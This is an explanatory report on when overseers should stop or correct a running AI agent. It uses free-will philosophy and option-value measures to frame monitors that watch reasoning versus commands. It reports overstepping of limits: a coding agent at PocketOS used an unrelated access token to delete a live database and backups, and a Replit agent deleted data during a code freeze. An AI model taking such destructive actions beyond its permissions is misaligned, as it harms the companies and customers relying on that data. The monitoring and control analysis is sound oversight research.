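# Stopping or correcting a running AI system early: does it remove options the system still has?

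## What is being stopped, when is it early, and what counts as an option?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps. It reads files, runs commands, logs in to other services and uses the results to choose its next step. Developers can try to make an agent behave well before anyone uses it, through training and tests, and investigators can work out afterwards what went wrong. Runtime intervention means watching the agent while it works and stopping or correcting it. An overseer is any person, organisation or program with the power to do that, and must decide whether and when to step in.

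An overseer who acts on the first worrying sign will sometimes stop an agent that would have done nothing wrong, and one who waits for actual misconduct may be too late to prevent the damage. A natural objection to stopping early is that the agent could still have behaved properly, and the stop removed that possibility. This objection is hard to assess without knowing what possibilities a running program has.

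### One run, step by step

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to migrate its customer database to a new server. The whole piece of work, from that instruction to its end, is one run. This one goes badly:

| Moment | What happens | Term |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | Disk space runs short, and the agent's written reasoning considers deleting the only backup | early sign |
| t2 | The agent issues the first command towards deletion | onset |
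| t3 | The backup is gone | loss |
| t4 | Someone needs the backup | harm |

A deviation is conduct outside what the agent's instructions and permissions allow. Nobody told this agent to delete a backup or said it could, so the deviation begins at t2, whether or not the deletion succeeds. The reasoning at t1 makes the deviation more likely but is not part of it. The point of no return is the last moment at which an intervention can still prevent the harm. Its timing depends less on the agent than on the systems around it.

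The gap between t2 and t3 can be very short. On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, was running a coding agent in a staging environment, a test version of its system. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relies largely on the founder's posts for its account. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem and found an access token in an unrelated file. It then deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single call to the cloud provider, Railway.

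Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Until that week, a deletion made through Railway's API was immediate and permanent, while one made through its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway then extended the 48-hour window to the API. In the terms used for the migration, this moved t3 from just after t2 to two days after t2, without any change to the agent.

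Accounts of the damage differ. A summary labeled as AI-generated in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. Railway has an interest in saying so, but its off-site disaster backups make the claim believable. If the data did come back, the point of no return was later than anyone at PocketOS could tell at the time. An overseer in the middle of a run will often be similarly unable to tell where that point is.

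At any of these moments an overseer has several ways to step in:

- hold one action: keep a single command from taking effect until somebody approves it;
- correct: give the agent a new instruction and let the run go on;
- pause: freeze the run with its state intact;
- roll back: return files and services to an earlier state;
- end the run: stop it for good;
- withdraw the model: take the underlying model out of use, in this run and all others.

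These differ a good deal in what they leave open, but the question of timing arises for every one of them.

### Two triggers

What triggers an intervention is a more useful guide to whether it is "early" than its timing by the clock or relative to the harm. In the free will literature, Vihvelin's *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*
distinguishes conditional intervention, which responds to the beginning of the unwanted act, from counterfactual intervention, which responds to an earlier event that reliably indicates the act is coming. Plainer names for these are onset intervention and prior-sign intervention. A monitor that ends the migration on reading the reasoning at t1 is a prior-sign intervener, while one that lets the reasoning pass and blocks the command at t2 is an onset intervener.

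Vihvelin distinguishes the two monitors by when they intervene. The prior-sign monitor steps in before the agent begins to delete, while the onset monitor steps in once it has begun. When there is no intervention, the monitors still differ in which "if" statements are true of the run. Under the onset monitor, if the agent had begun to delete, the monitor would have kept it from succeeding. Under the prior-sign monitor, if the agent had shown the sign, it would never have begun. The distinction doesn't depend on the means, since both monitors might end the run in exactly the same way. It doesn't depend on foresight either, since an onset monitor may be able to predict the deletion and simply not act on the prediction. An overseer can use either method or both, and Vihvelin notes that a machine can fill either role as well as a person can.

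In the PocketOS case, an overseer might have treated the agent's discovery of a token in a file unrelated to its task as an early sign. The onset was the agent's call to the provider, Railway. That one call also carried out the deletion, which was over within a few seconds, so an onset monitor would have had to intercept the call before it reached Railway.

Classing a stop at t1 as a response to a sign needs some defence, because Vihvelin's onset trigger covers mental acts as well as outward ones. An intervener who waits for the start of a decision and then acts counts as conditional. If the written reasoning at t1 were already the start of a decision to delete, a stop at t1 would therefore be an onset intervention by her standard. This report instead draws the line at conduct and treats reasoning that has not yet led to a command as a sign, partly because such text is a poor record of what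 the system has decided. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to openly available reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The chains often mixed conflicting signals, and either kind could come before a refusal or a harmful answer. In one example, the model's reasoning flags the request as illegal, and the model then supplies the instructions anyway. Reasoning that dwells on deleting a backup may likewise end in a question to the operator.

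A drawback of this choice is that, where the text at t1 reads like a firm decision ("I will now remove the backup"), Vihvelin would classify as conditional interventions some stops that count here as prior-sign interventions. Her conclusions about counterfactual intervention do not automatically apply to those stops.

### What an option is

An option is a continuation that the system can still bring about from its present state, with the tools, permissions and time it has. This requires both a general ability and an opportunity, and a system can have the ability without the opportunity. A language model that can write a clear question to its operator has the general ability to ask permission in every run. But if the company has left the agent to work overnight with no channel to a human, or with a time limit that expires before anyone wakes up, the agent cannot ask now. In Locke's example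 of the contented prisoner, which Vihvelin retells, someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks it. The man wakes, likes it there and stays. Trying the door is one of his options, but walking out is not, even though he is able to walk.

"Permissions" can mean either what an operator has authorised or what the access controls allow, and an option requires only access. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent on the Replit platform deleted a live company database during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any changes to production systems. The freeze made the deletion a deviation, but it was still an option because the agent had access. In the PocketOS case, better access control would have removed the option entirely. Abdelwahab explains that the token gave access to the whole account, while Railway also offers tokens for a single project that can be narrowed to one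 environment. With a token for only the staging environment, the agent could have misinterpreted its task just as badly, but it could not have reached the live database.

At t1, then, the migrating agent has at least these options:

- finish within its instructions, for instance by moving the data in smaller batches;
- ask the operator what to do about the space;
- delete the backup;
- begin to delete the backup, then cancel.

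Starting an action and then cancelling it counts as an option only where the environment allows it. Under Railway's old interface, an agent that issued the deletion could not cancel it, whatever it reasoned next. The new interface allows 48 hours to cancel, which gives every agent that uses the service an option it didn't have before.

### Counting options and valuing them

Any intervention shortens or changes this list, and the obvious way to measure by how much is to count the options. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) showed that counting is the only way to rank menus, or sets of options, that satisfies three plausible assumptions, which *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) sets out. First, any two menus with a single option each offer the same freedom. Second, a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option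 alone. Third, adding the same new option to two menus, or removing the same option from both, doesn't change their ranking.

In the migration, this means that "ask" alone and "delete" alone offer equal freedom. Adding "finish" to both keeps them equal, so {ask, finish} offers as much freedom as {delete, finish}. "Finish" alone and "begin and cancel" alone are also equal, so adding "delete" to both makes {delete, finish} equal to {delete, begin and cancel}. An agent that can only ask or finish therefore has exactly as much freedom as one that can only delete the backup or begin deleting it and then cancel. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the counting principle naive.

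Foster traces the result to the assumption that all one-option menus are equal. Relaxing the other two assumptions leaves only three rankings, which are counting, counting up to some ceiling, and treating all menus alike. He thinks the assumption is defensible when we know nothing about the quality of the options. When we do know something, its supporters have to explain why they ignore it. With software, it is also hard to decide what to count. An agent could delete the backup with any of a dozen commands, now or in ten seconds, and whether these are one option or many depends on who draws up the list. The four options above are already someone's grouping of an enormous number of possible texts.

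The other approach looks at how good the options are. Its simplest form, which Foster discusses under the name of indirect utility, gives a menu the value of its best member and no credit for the rest. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu first and an item from it later, and allowed for someone who strictly prefers two menus combined to either of them alone. That cannot happen if only the best member counts and everyone knows in advance which member it is. It makes good sense for a person who does not yet know what will suit her. Foster describes a way to put a number on this, due to Kenneth Arrow: for each preference that might turn out to be the relevant one, take the best option on the menu, then average these best values according to how probable each preference is. With two possible cases,

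V(menu) = p₁ × (best value in case 1) + p₂ × (best value in case 2).

Suppose, using invented numbers for the migration, that the operator answers messages half the time. Asking her is worth 10 to the company if she answers and 0 if she doesn't, while finishing in small batches is worth 6 either way. Deleting without permission, and starting a deletion only to cancel it, are worth less than 6 in both cases. If the agent learns which case it is in before it has to commit, the full menu is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Asking alone would be worth 5 and finishing alone 6, so having both options is worth more than having only one, which is the pattern Kreps allowed for.

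At t1, an overseer could restrict the agent in two ways. If the overseer removes the delete command from the agent's tools, the agent loses two of its four options, but the value stays at 8. If the overseer instead cuts the line to the operator, the agent loses only one option, but the value falls to 6. Removing the delete command is therefore the greater loss when we count options, but only cutting the line is a loss when we measure their value.

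AI researchers came to a similar measure from a practical worry, that an agent might complete its task and ruin something its designers never thought to mention. Turner and colleagues, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), proposed to track how well the agent could pursue many different goals, whatever its actual one. The attainable utility of a goal is the best the agent could do at it from where it stands. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) writes the penalty for taking action a in state s, before rescaling, as

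Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where Qᵢ is the attainable utility of goal i and a₀ is a baseline action, for instance doing nothing. Take two goals and score each from 0 to 1. If the agent does nothing, it could restore last month's records with a score of 0.9 and free disk space with a score of 0.6. After it deletes the backup, the scores are 0 and 1. The penalty is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3.

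The gain in disk space adds to the penalty, whereas an average of Arrow's kind would let it offset the loss. Two measures based on the value of options can therefore score the same deletion differently. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* explains that penalising change in both directions helps to avoid giving the agent an incentive to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. Turner and colleagues found that the method avoided side effects even when they chose the extra goals at random, with no list of what counts as a side effect. *Calibrating Conservatism* lists three weaknesses in the original version: somebody has to compute the best attainable result for every extra goal, there is no principled way to set the penalty's weight, and there is no guarantee about how often the agent will still act unacceptably.

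*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) uses a related measure that is closer to counting, based on which states of the world the agent can still reach. It treats attainable utility as a generalisation of this idea. The paper rejects the cruder test of whether the starting state remains reachable, because that test is insensitive to magnitude. An agent that has irreversibly deleted one old log file already receives the full penalty, so deleting the backup as well adds nothing to it.

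For most oversight purposes, weighing options by their value is a better guide than counting them, because overseers usually know something about the options' quality. For example, a false start at deletion is worth less than a question to the operator. Counting is still useful as a check on overseers, because an overseer who values only the options she approves of can remove nearly all of a system's options and report no loss.

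Both measures, however, assume that the chooser controls the choice. Foster cites Walter Bossert's observation that Pattanaik and Xu leave no chance of an undesirable option coming about unintentionally, and adds that if nature picked from the menu at random, adding a poor option could make the menu worse. Agents that guess fall between full control and random choice. Suppose the migrating agent picks well 98 times in 100, for a result worth 8, and deletes the backup the other 2 times, which loses 1,000. On average the company gets 0.98 × 8 − 0.02 × 1,000, or about −12. If the option to delete is removed, the agent always picks well and the company gets 8, so it is about 20 better off when the agent has one option fewer.

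### Does software have options at all?

A sceptic may reply that the agent's options are not real, because a program is deterministic. A language model picks its words with some randomness, but the randomness comes from a generator that starts from a number, the seed, and the same input with the same seed gives the same output. On this view, only one continuation can follow at t1, so the agent never had four options, and an early stop cannot remove alternatives that did not exist.

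Philosophers have long faced the same argument about people. Vihvelin recalls G. E. Moore's remark, in his *Ethics* of 1911, that "can" has more than one sense. In one sense, if determinism is true, nobody can ever do anything other than what they do, because anything else would be inconsistent with the past and the laws of nature. But "he could have done otherwise" may also mean that he would have done otherwise if he had chosen to, or if he had seen good reason to. That can be true of a deterministic agent, including the migrating agent, which would have moved the data in small batches if the operator had written "keep the backup".

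A coin toss illustrates the point without involving choice. Vihvelin observes that a toss can be fair without being chancy in the physicist's sense. Roughly, a deterministic toss is fair if the coin can land either way given the laws of nature and the intrinsic facts about the coin, its surroundings and the thrower's abilities just before the toss. The clause about abilities rules out a thrower who can bring up heads at will. A bet on a fair toss still stands even if the loser proves that physics determined the result.

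She also shows that the stricter way of speaking can lead to fatalism. A fatalist reasons that he can eat pancakes tomorrow only if he can do so given all the facts, that the facts include his eating nothing but corn flakes tomorrow, and that he therefore cannot eat pancakes. The sceptic about software does not make this mistake, because he holds fixed only the present state and the way the program works. But in both cases, what a thing can do depends on what we hold fixed, and if we hold enough fixed, it has no alternatives.

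"Could" has two senses. "Could, given exactly this state" holds everything fixed, including the exact text of the reasoning and the random seed. "Could, given its abilities and situation" holds fixed the model's abilities, tools, access rights, remaining time and the condition of the files, but lets the seed and small accidents of the run vary, such as how soon the operator replies. "Option" here always has this second, looser sense.

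The strict sense is coherent but doesn't help an overseer, because a deterministic run always has exactly one option in this sense. The same agent would have one option with Railway's old interface and one with the new interface, which has a 48-hour grace period, even though engineers build and pay for such differences. In the looser sense, an agent's options depend on things an overseer can change. Saying that the agent could have asked, in this looser sense, doesn't imply that it has free will or that losing the chance to ask is bad for it.

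An engineer can test software in a way that nobody can test a person, by saving the state at t1, restoring it a hundred times and letting each run continue under a different seed. If ten runs end in deletion and forty in a question, both options were open at t1. The test can show that an option was open but not that it was closed, because an option can be available even if the agent is unlikely to take it. An agent with a working delete command may leave it unused in all hundred runs and still have the option, just as a fair coin that never happens to land tails could have done so.

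How much may vary is less clear. Almost any model will do almost anything its tools allow if the prompt is perverse enough, so allowing every possible prompt would reduce the list of options to a list of tools. A reasonable limit is to allow only variations the run might ordinarily meet during the task, such as another seed, a slow reply or a differently worded error message. Some cases will still be unclear. Vihvelin concedes that "could have chosen otherwise" is hard to analyse, and that attempts to do so before Frankfurt's paper looked unpromising. With software, much of the work is checking records, since somebody has written down the tools, the access rights and the time limit.

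### Three questions in one

Whether stopping a system early removes its options is three separate questions, and much of the confusion comes from answering one with an argument about another.

One distinction is whether the overseer acts at all. A silent monitor is ready to step in throughout the run but never does. Harry Frankfurt's thought experiment about a watcher who never has to intervene has convinced many philosophers that mere readiness can leave a person without alternatives. Vihvelin argues that it cannot. Whoever is right, a monitor that kills the migration at t1 differs from a silent one because it actually intervenes.

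If the overseer does act, it must also choose a trigger. Here the choice is between a stop at t1, when all four continuations are still open, and a stop at t2, when the agent has already taken up one of them. Both stops take something away, and the question is whether the earlier one takes away more.

Whether an action removes options also depends on whose options are counted. Attainable utility preservation considers the agent's own ability to pursue goals. *Be Considerate* (2021) also discusses approaches that consider others, including one that rewards an agent according to an estimate of the human's empowerment, meaning the human's ability to control the state of things. The two perspectives give different results in the migration. Deleting the backup gives the agent more disk space, but leaves whoever turns up at t4 with no way to recover a lost record. Ending the run at t1 removes every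 continuation the agent had and may prevent the company from completing its migration that night, but it keeps the record safe. After the PocketOS deletion, according to the founder's account in Live Science, some rental firms could not find the records of people arriving to pick up their cars. Those people had fewer options because of a run they had no part in.

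## Does a monitor that never intervenes take options away?

Suppose the agent runs short of disk space during the database migration, moves the data in smaller batches, and finishes by morning with the backup intact. A monitor read the agent's reasoning all night and would have ended the run as soon as the agent considered deleting the backup, but the agent never did. Although the monitor had no effect on what happened, it may have removed the agent's option to delete the backup. Philosophers have argued about a case with the same structure for more than fifty years.

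### Jones and Black

People who want to avoid blame say "I had no choice" or "I couldn't help it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) interprets these excuses as appeals to this principle, according to which nobody is morally responsible for an action unless they could have acted differently. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, tried to show that the principle is false. He needed an example of someone who plainly acts of his own accord but has no alternative.

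He first tries a threat. Jones has already decided, for his own reasons, to do something when another person threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that. Jones would have given in, as any reasonable man would, but in fact he acts on his earlier decision and the threat plays no part. A critic can reply that Jones was still free to defy the threat and take the penalty. So Frankfurt swaps the threat for a watcher:

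1. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not show his hand.
2. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. He knows from experience that Jones's face always twitches before he decides one way and never before he decides the other.
3. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide the wrong way, he makes sure that Jones decides and acts as Black wishes. He might use a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with the brain. Anyone who thinks a method leaves Jones a way out may give Black a stronger one.
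4. Jones decides, for reasons of his own, on the very thing Black wants. Black does nothing.

Black is a silent monitor who watches for an early sign.

Jones arguably has no alternative, because he performs the action whether he decides on it himself or Black makes him decide on it. Frankfurt grants that it is in a way up to Jones whether he acts on his own or under Black's control, but not which action he performs. When Jones decides on his own, Black does not intervene, and everything would have happened the same way and for the same reasons without him. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is fully responsible for something he could not have avoided, and he proposes a narrower principle: a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it *only because* he could not have done otherwise.

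Vihvelin reports almost unanimous agreement that the old principle is false among compatibilists, who hold that determinism leaves room for responsibility. Nearly everyone on both sides also assumed that a watcher who could predict Jones well enough would leave him only one course of action, simply by being ready to intervene. This assumption matters for an overseer because, if it is right, the monitor over the migration removed options all night without doing anything.

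### The first move

Vihvelin rejects the assumption, and her reasons differ for the two triggers. An onset intervener can act only once the agent has begun the unwanted thing, so the agent can always begin it. She illustrates this with a variation on Locke's contented prisoner. The door is unlocked, but a jailer stands ready to lock it as soon as the man moves towards it, or a latch drops when he first starts to form the resolution to leave. However fast the jailer or the latch is, the prisoner has to do something first, and that first move is up to him. In her terms, an onset intervener takes away freedom of action but cannot take away freedom of will.

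So a silent monitor can remove an option even on Vihvelin's view. If an onset monitor would certainly catch the command to delete the backup, the agent can still issue the command but cannot delete the backup, just as Locke's prisoner could not walk out.

She thinks this is enough to defend the principle against stories about onset interveners. If someone had stood ready to force John Wilkes Booth to kill Lincoln, Booth would still be responsible for killing him, although he could not have avoided it. But the principle requires only that Booth could have done something else, and choosing differently would count.

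Vihvelin makes the stronger claim that a prior-sign intervener who does not act takes nothing away. She points out that the government has the power to jail her and so to prevent her from doing all sorts of things. It has not used that power, and she is free to do as she likes. She sees no reason why Black's unused power should be different.

### A coin that never lands tails

Vihvelin's main argument is a story about a bet. Every evening she bets heads on a coin toss and another player bets tails. The result depends on real physical chance, with a probability of one half for each side. But she has a friend, again called Black, who can somehow predict in the morning how that evening's toss will turn out if nobody interferes. When he predicts tails, he substitutes a weighted coin or hides a magnet under the table. He is done by noon and may be asleep when the coin is tossed.

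| Black's prediction | What he does | Chance of tails at the toss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | nothing | ½ | heads |
| tails | fixes the toss | 0 | heads |

The coin lands heads every time, so the other player would be crazy to go on betting. But Vihvelin denies that the player can ask for his money back after an evening when Black left the toss alone, because the coin could have landed tails and he was unlucky. If the game continues, Black will have cheated him on about half the evenings.

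The player could insist that the coin might have landed tails if Black had not existed. That could be true simply because the toss was a matter of chance. But in that case, Vihvelin answers, the coin also might have landed tails if Bill Clinton had not existed, and a casino would not refund a bet because Clinton exists.

Where, then, does the impression come from that the coin *cannot* land tails? Let P stand for "the coin lands heads". What the story guarantees about each toss is

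(P and possibly not-P) or (P and necessarily P),

where the first half describes the untouched tosses and the second the fixed ones. Those who say that the coin cannot land tails infer

necessarily P.

This step is invalid. Whatever happens either had to happen or did not have to, so the long statement is true of anything that happens and adds nothing to P. If the inference were valid, we could infer "the coin had to land heads" from "the coin landed heads", for any coin. That is fatalism, and it does not depend on Black.

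A second argument that the coin cannot land tails is a proof by contradiction. If the coin landed tails, Black would have foreseen that and prevented it, so the coin does not land tails. Vihvelin replies that the supposition is incompatible with the rest of the story. If the coin lands tails, then Black predicted wrongly, changed his mind, or his magnet failed. The proof shows that the coin never lands tails when Black succeeds, but it doesn't settle whether a coin he leaves untouched is able to land tails.

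The third route chains two "would have" statements. If the coin were about to land tails, Black would have predicted it and intervened. If he had intervened, the coin would have had to land heads. So if the coin were about to land tails, it would have had to land heads. This pattern is unreliable with "would have" statements. A careful person standing on a bridge without a parachute could truthfully say that she would have put one on if she were going to jump, and that a parachute would save her. She should not infer that a jump would be safe.

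The player never wins because the story gives Black perfect foresight of a chance event. If Black were only guessing, he would leave about half the tosses alone, half of those would land tails, and the player would win about one evening in four. Many readers find such foresight impossible. The objection that a free choice cannot be predicted in this way underlies a separate criticism of Frankfurt, the dilemma defence. Vihvelin sympathises with this objection but does not rely on it, since Frankfurt's story needs Black to be at least as well informed.

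### Reasoning back to the sign

Fischer (2008), in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and Frankfurt*, defends the view that Jones has no alternative. Much of the exchange that followed is set out by Kittle (2014), in *Vihvelin and Fischer on ‘pre-decisional’ intervention*. Fischer accepts Vihvelin's verdict about the coin but thinks the case is a poor match for Frankfurt's, because her Black goes to bed and Frankfurt's stays at his post until Jones has acted. He also defends the chained argument. An invalid pattern can have good instances, and he takes this to be one:

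- If Jones were about to refrain (absent intervention), the sign would already have appeared.
- If the sign had appeared, Black would have forced him to act.
- So if Jones were about to refrain, he would become unable to refrain.

Fischer thinks chains of this kind fail when the two premises are about different imagined situations, which he calls "world-hopping". In a standard example, if J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, had been born in Russia, he would have been a Communist, and if he had been a Communist, he would have been a traitor. It does not follow that a Russian-born Hoover would have been a traitor, because the second premise is about an American Hoover. Fischer finds no such shift in Frankfurt's story, where one imagined situation contains both the sign and Black's response.

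He adds in a note that the philosopher David Lewis showed how to strengthen the premises of such a chain to make it valid. The usual way is to add the first supposition to the second premise, which becomes "if Jones were about to refrain *and* the sign had appeared, Black would have forced him." That premise is hard to deny, so the argument depends mainly on the first premise, where the reasoning runs backwards from what Jones is about to do to an earlier sign. Fischer knows that some philosophers dispute the first premise, but points out that Vihvelin had given no argument against it.

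Her answer, also from 2008, is an objection to that backward step. As Kittle reports it, Vihvelin rejects any argument that goes from a different present to a different past and then forward to a different future, at least when we want to know what some event would have caused. Her example is Sara, a cautious woman on a roof with no parachute. To find out what a jump would do to her, we keep the past as it was and don't give her a parachute just because a cautious person would have worn one. In Jones's case, we likewise keep fixed that Black saw no sign and did nothing. If we then suppose that Jones chooses differently, nobody stops him, so he still has his alternatives.

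Vihvelin also replies to the complaint that her Black goes home early. In her example, set in a deterministic world, Jones turns down a bike ride and goes for a walk. Black, who can calculate everything in advance, predicted that morning that Jones would do what Black wanted, and took the rest of the day off. He had no reason to stay, because a predictor that good can predict, and act on the prediction if he needs to, as early as he likes.

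Kittle agrees with her on this but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that the coin and Jones are alike and that neither has an alternative. He sees nothing wrong with reasoning backwards in itself. Suppose he and his wife each have one set of keys and there are no spares. If his keys were not in the house, his wife would have taken them by accident that morning, and if she had, he could not have left the house that afternoon. So if his keys were missing, he could not have left. That argument reasons back and then forward, and it is a good one. The argument about Sara fails because it confuses a Sara who would jump only with a parachute with a Sara who jumps without one.

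For Kittle, a coin is "about to land tails" if it will land tails unless somebody interferes. Without interference, every toss would land either heads or tails. If it would land heads, it does, and if it would land tails, Black makes it land heads, so the coin cannot land tails.

These cases show that the coin never lands tails, which Vihvelin accepts. To conclude that it cannot land tails, Kittle needs a further condition, which he states: a coin can land tails only if no outside force would turn it to heads were it headed for tails. This is plausible when the force is already in place, like a locked door, but less plausible for an untouched coin in the evening, with Black asleep and no magnet under the table. Logic alone does not settle whether to accept the condition. Vihvelin has shown that the usual argument from "never" to "cannot" fails, but its conclusion could still be true.

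### A bridge that appears when needed

Cohen raises a different kind of objection in *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases*, starting from a distinction that Vihvelin herself draws in later work. A narrow ability consists of skills and capacities, while a wide ability also requires opportunity. An option, in the sense used for a running system, is close to a wide ability. Cohen argues that responsibility requires the wide ability, since nobody could blame the swimmer Michael Phelps for failing to swim 200 metres in a dry part of the Grand Canyon.

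He then imagines a case in which Black would help. Julie stands at the edge of a cliff. An injured camper needs help on the next cliff, which is too far away to jump to. Black is hundreds of miles away, but he has put a device in Julie's brain that detects an involuntary sign that she is about to decide to step towards the camper. If it detects the sign, Black will press a button and a bridge will appear. Julie knows all this. She does not want to be late for a concert, so she walks away, and no bridge appears.

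Cohen takes it as obvious that Julie had the wide ability to help. The best explanation is that Black *would have* produced the bridge if the sign had occurred. If an idle helper's readiness can give Julie an option, an idle preventer's readiness should be able to take one from Jones. Cohen finds it arbitrary to say that idle interveners only add abilities, and he reverses the case so that a bridge is already there and Black will remove it if the sign appears. Julie knows about Black and Jones does not, but this doesn't matter because Black's button works the same way whatever they know.

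Vihvelin could reply by treating Julie as she treats Sara. If we keep it fixed that no sign occurred and suppose that Julie steps off anyway, no bridge appears and she falls. On that reading, Julie never had the wide ability to help. This reply is consistent but hard to accept, because Julie knew that a bridge would be there if she decided to cross, and "I couldn't have helped" would sound like a poor excuse from her. Cohen's case is stronger than the chained argument because it makes this problem with Vihvelin's view easy to see and does not depend on a disputed pattern of inference.

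Neil Levy has used similar enabling cases to argue for the more radical claim, quoted by Cohen, that the mere presence of an intervener "can strip an agent of a responsibility underwriting capacity". Jones would then lose some of his responsibility along with his alternatives, and Frankfurt's example would fail for a reason Frankfurt did not consider. Haji and McKenna, and separately Cova, have replied to Levy. Cohen distances himself from Levy's claim, since his own argument takes from Jones only the ability to do otherwise. Kittle accepts a more modest version, that an intervener's presence can, and often does, change what an agent is able to do. He thinks the word "counterfactual" hides this, since Black is as real a part of the story as Jones even though he never intervenes.

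Unlike Black in Frankfurt's example, a software monitor can take options away without intervening, simply by slowing the agent down. A monitor that holds each command for two seconds to check it adds over half an hour to a run of a thousand commands. If the run has a deadline, the agent may no longer have time to finish in small batches, even though the monitor never blocks anything.

### Which facts to hold fixed

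Part of the disagreement comes from the word "could", whose meaning depends on what we hold fixed, as it did with deterministic software. Kaiserman's *Alternative possibilities in context* gives the example "Tom can't speak French", which may mean that the rules forbid it, that Tom never learned the language or that somebody has gagged him. Jones could not have done otherwise if we hold fixed that Black is there with his plans and powers, but he could have if we leave Black out.

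Kaiserman thinks a defender of the old principle cannot rescue it by saying that responsibility depends on the reading that leaves Black out. We excuse Ann if she steals a bag because of her kleptomania, but not if she steals it for her own reasons, even if a latent kleptomania would have made her steal it had she decided not to. To get both verdicts, the defender has to hold the kleptomania fixed only when it actually caused the theft. But then the cause of the theft already explains both verdicts, and what Ann could have done adds nothing. Kaiserman compares this to defining bachelors as people who can walk on Mars and then adjusting "can" until the definition fits only unmarried men.

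This is a good argument about what makes people responsible, but it is compatible with "could" being context-sensitive, which Kaiserman accepts. An overseer can use that context-sensitivity. She wants to know what may happen next and what would change if she removed a safeguard. To answer the second question, she has to leave the safeguard out of the facts she holds fixed.

In *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention* (2012), Fischer still thinks that the presence of Black, the silent monitor, rules out alternatives, perhaps together with other features of the case. But he considers Black's presence irrelevant to whether Jones is responsible to some degree for something, because it plays no part in explaining what Jones did.

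Fischer has to deal with an example in which John sees a child struggling in the sea, could apparently save her with little effort, and walks on. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him if he had jumped in. John would be responsible for failing to save the child if there were no sharks, but he does not seem to be when they are there, even though they do nothing and have no effect on his behaviour. Fischer answers that the sharks change what John is responsible for, but not whether he is responsible at all. Their presence alone removed his option of saving the child. But they would attack only once he was in the water, which makes them onset interveners. Vihvelin can therefore agree that the sharks removed an option and still deny that a monitor watching for early signs removes any if it never intervenes.

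### Power that nobody uses

Many political philosophers would object to Vihvelin's remark about the government. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree when someone else has the power to interfere in her choices at will, even if that power is never used. His standard example is the slave of a kindly master. The master may never interfere, but the slave lives as he likes only because the master permits it. Pettit calls this domination and defines freedom as its absence. Domination can be ended without abolishing the power to interfere. For example, a court that can imprison people only under laws they can contest interferes with them without dominating them.

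Ian Carter, in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), and Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), think that other people's power over you affects your freedom only through the probability of interference. This is the probability that somebody would stop you if you tried to act, which can be high even if nobody ever has to. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could subdue a whole community but has no wish to and keeps to himself. On this view, his neighbours lose no freedom if he really will not interfere.

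Pettit objects that if freedom depended only on the probability of interference, a slave could make himself freer by flattering his master. Carter and Kramer reply that freedom should be measured over combinations of actions. The slave who flatters can now travel, but he cannot both travel and refuse to flatter, so their measure still counts a loss of freedom. This answers much of the objection, but the two sides still disagree about a master who would let the slave travel without being flattered.

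Pettit's account applies only to someone with interests and a standing of her own, who can be at another's mercy and is wronged by it. Whether an AI agent is such a being is an open question, and if it is not, no monitor can dominate it. Carter and Kramer's measure requires only a list of things the agent might do and, for each, the chance that somebody would prevent it. An engineer could estimate those chances for the migration, whether or not the result should be called freedom. On this measure, a monitor that would almost certainly block the deletion counts as a large restriction on deletion, even in a run where the monitor never acts.

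Pettit's account applies more directly to the people involved. If a provider can end any customer's run whenever it likes, without giving reasons or hearing an appeal, then the company with the database works only with the provider's permission, even if the provider has never ended a run. The company could ask the provider to publish its grounds for stopping a run and to give customers a way to contest a stop, and neither would weaken the monitor.

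### A migration that finishes with no alarm

In the successful migration, the monitor was ready to end the run if the agent's reasoning turned to deleting the backup. Suppose the company saves the state just before disk space runs short and continues the run from there 100 times in an isolated copy, with the monitor off. To use invented numbers, the agent considers deleting the backup in its reasoning in 30 of these runs, and deletes it in 10 of those 30. With the monitor on, it would stop all 30, and the other 70 would finish without deleting the backup.

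The agent never deletes the backup under this monitor, but whether it *can* depends on what we hold fixed and when we ask. Before the shortage, no continuation ends in deletion if we count the monitor as part of the surroundings, which is Fischer's and Kittle's result, but ten do if we leave it out. Once the shortage has passed without a worrying thought, the agent has passed the monitor's check. It still has a working delete command, and a monitor that reads only reasoning would not stop it from using it. The agent is then in the same position as Vihvelin's untouched coin on the evening of the toss.

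In the hundred continuations, 20 of the 30 stopped runs would not have deleted anything. In some of those 20, the agent would have considered deletion, rejected it and asked the operator. If a silent monitor removes the option to delete, as it does on Fischer's way of counting, it must also remove this route to a harmless ending. But the monitor still leaves the agent many courses of action, whereas Frankfurt's Black leaves Jones only one. On every view, the agent can still finish in batches, provided that it gets there without the thought that triggers the monitor.

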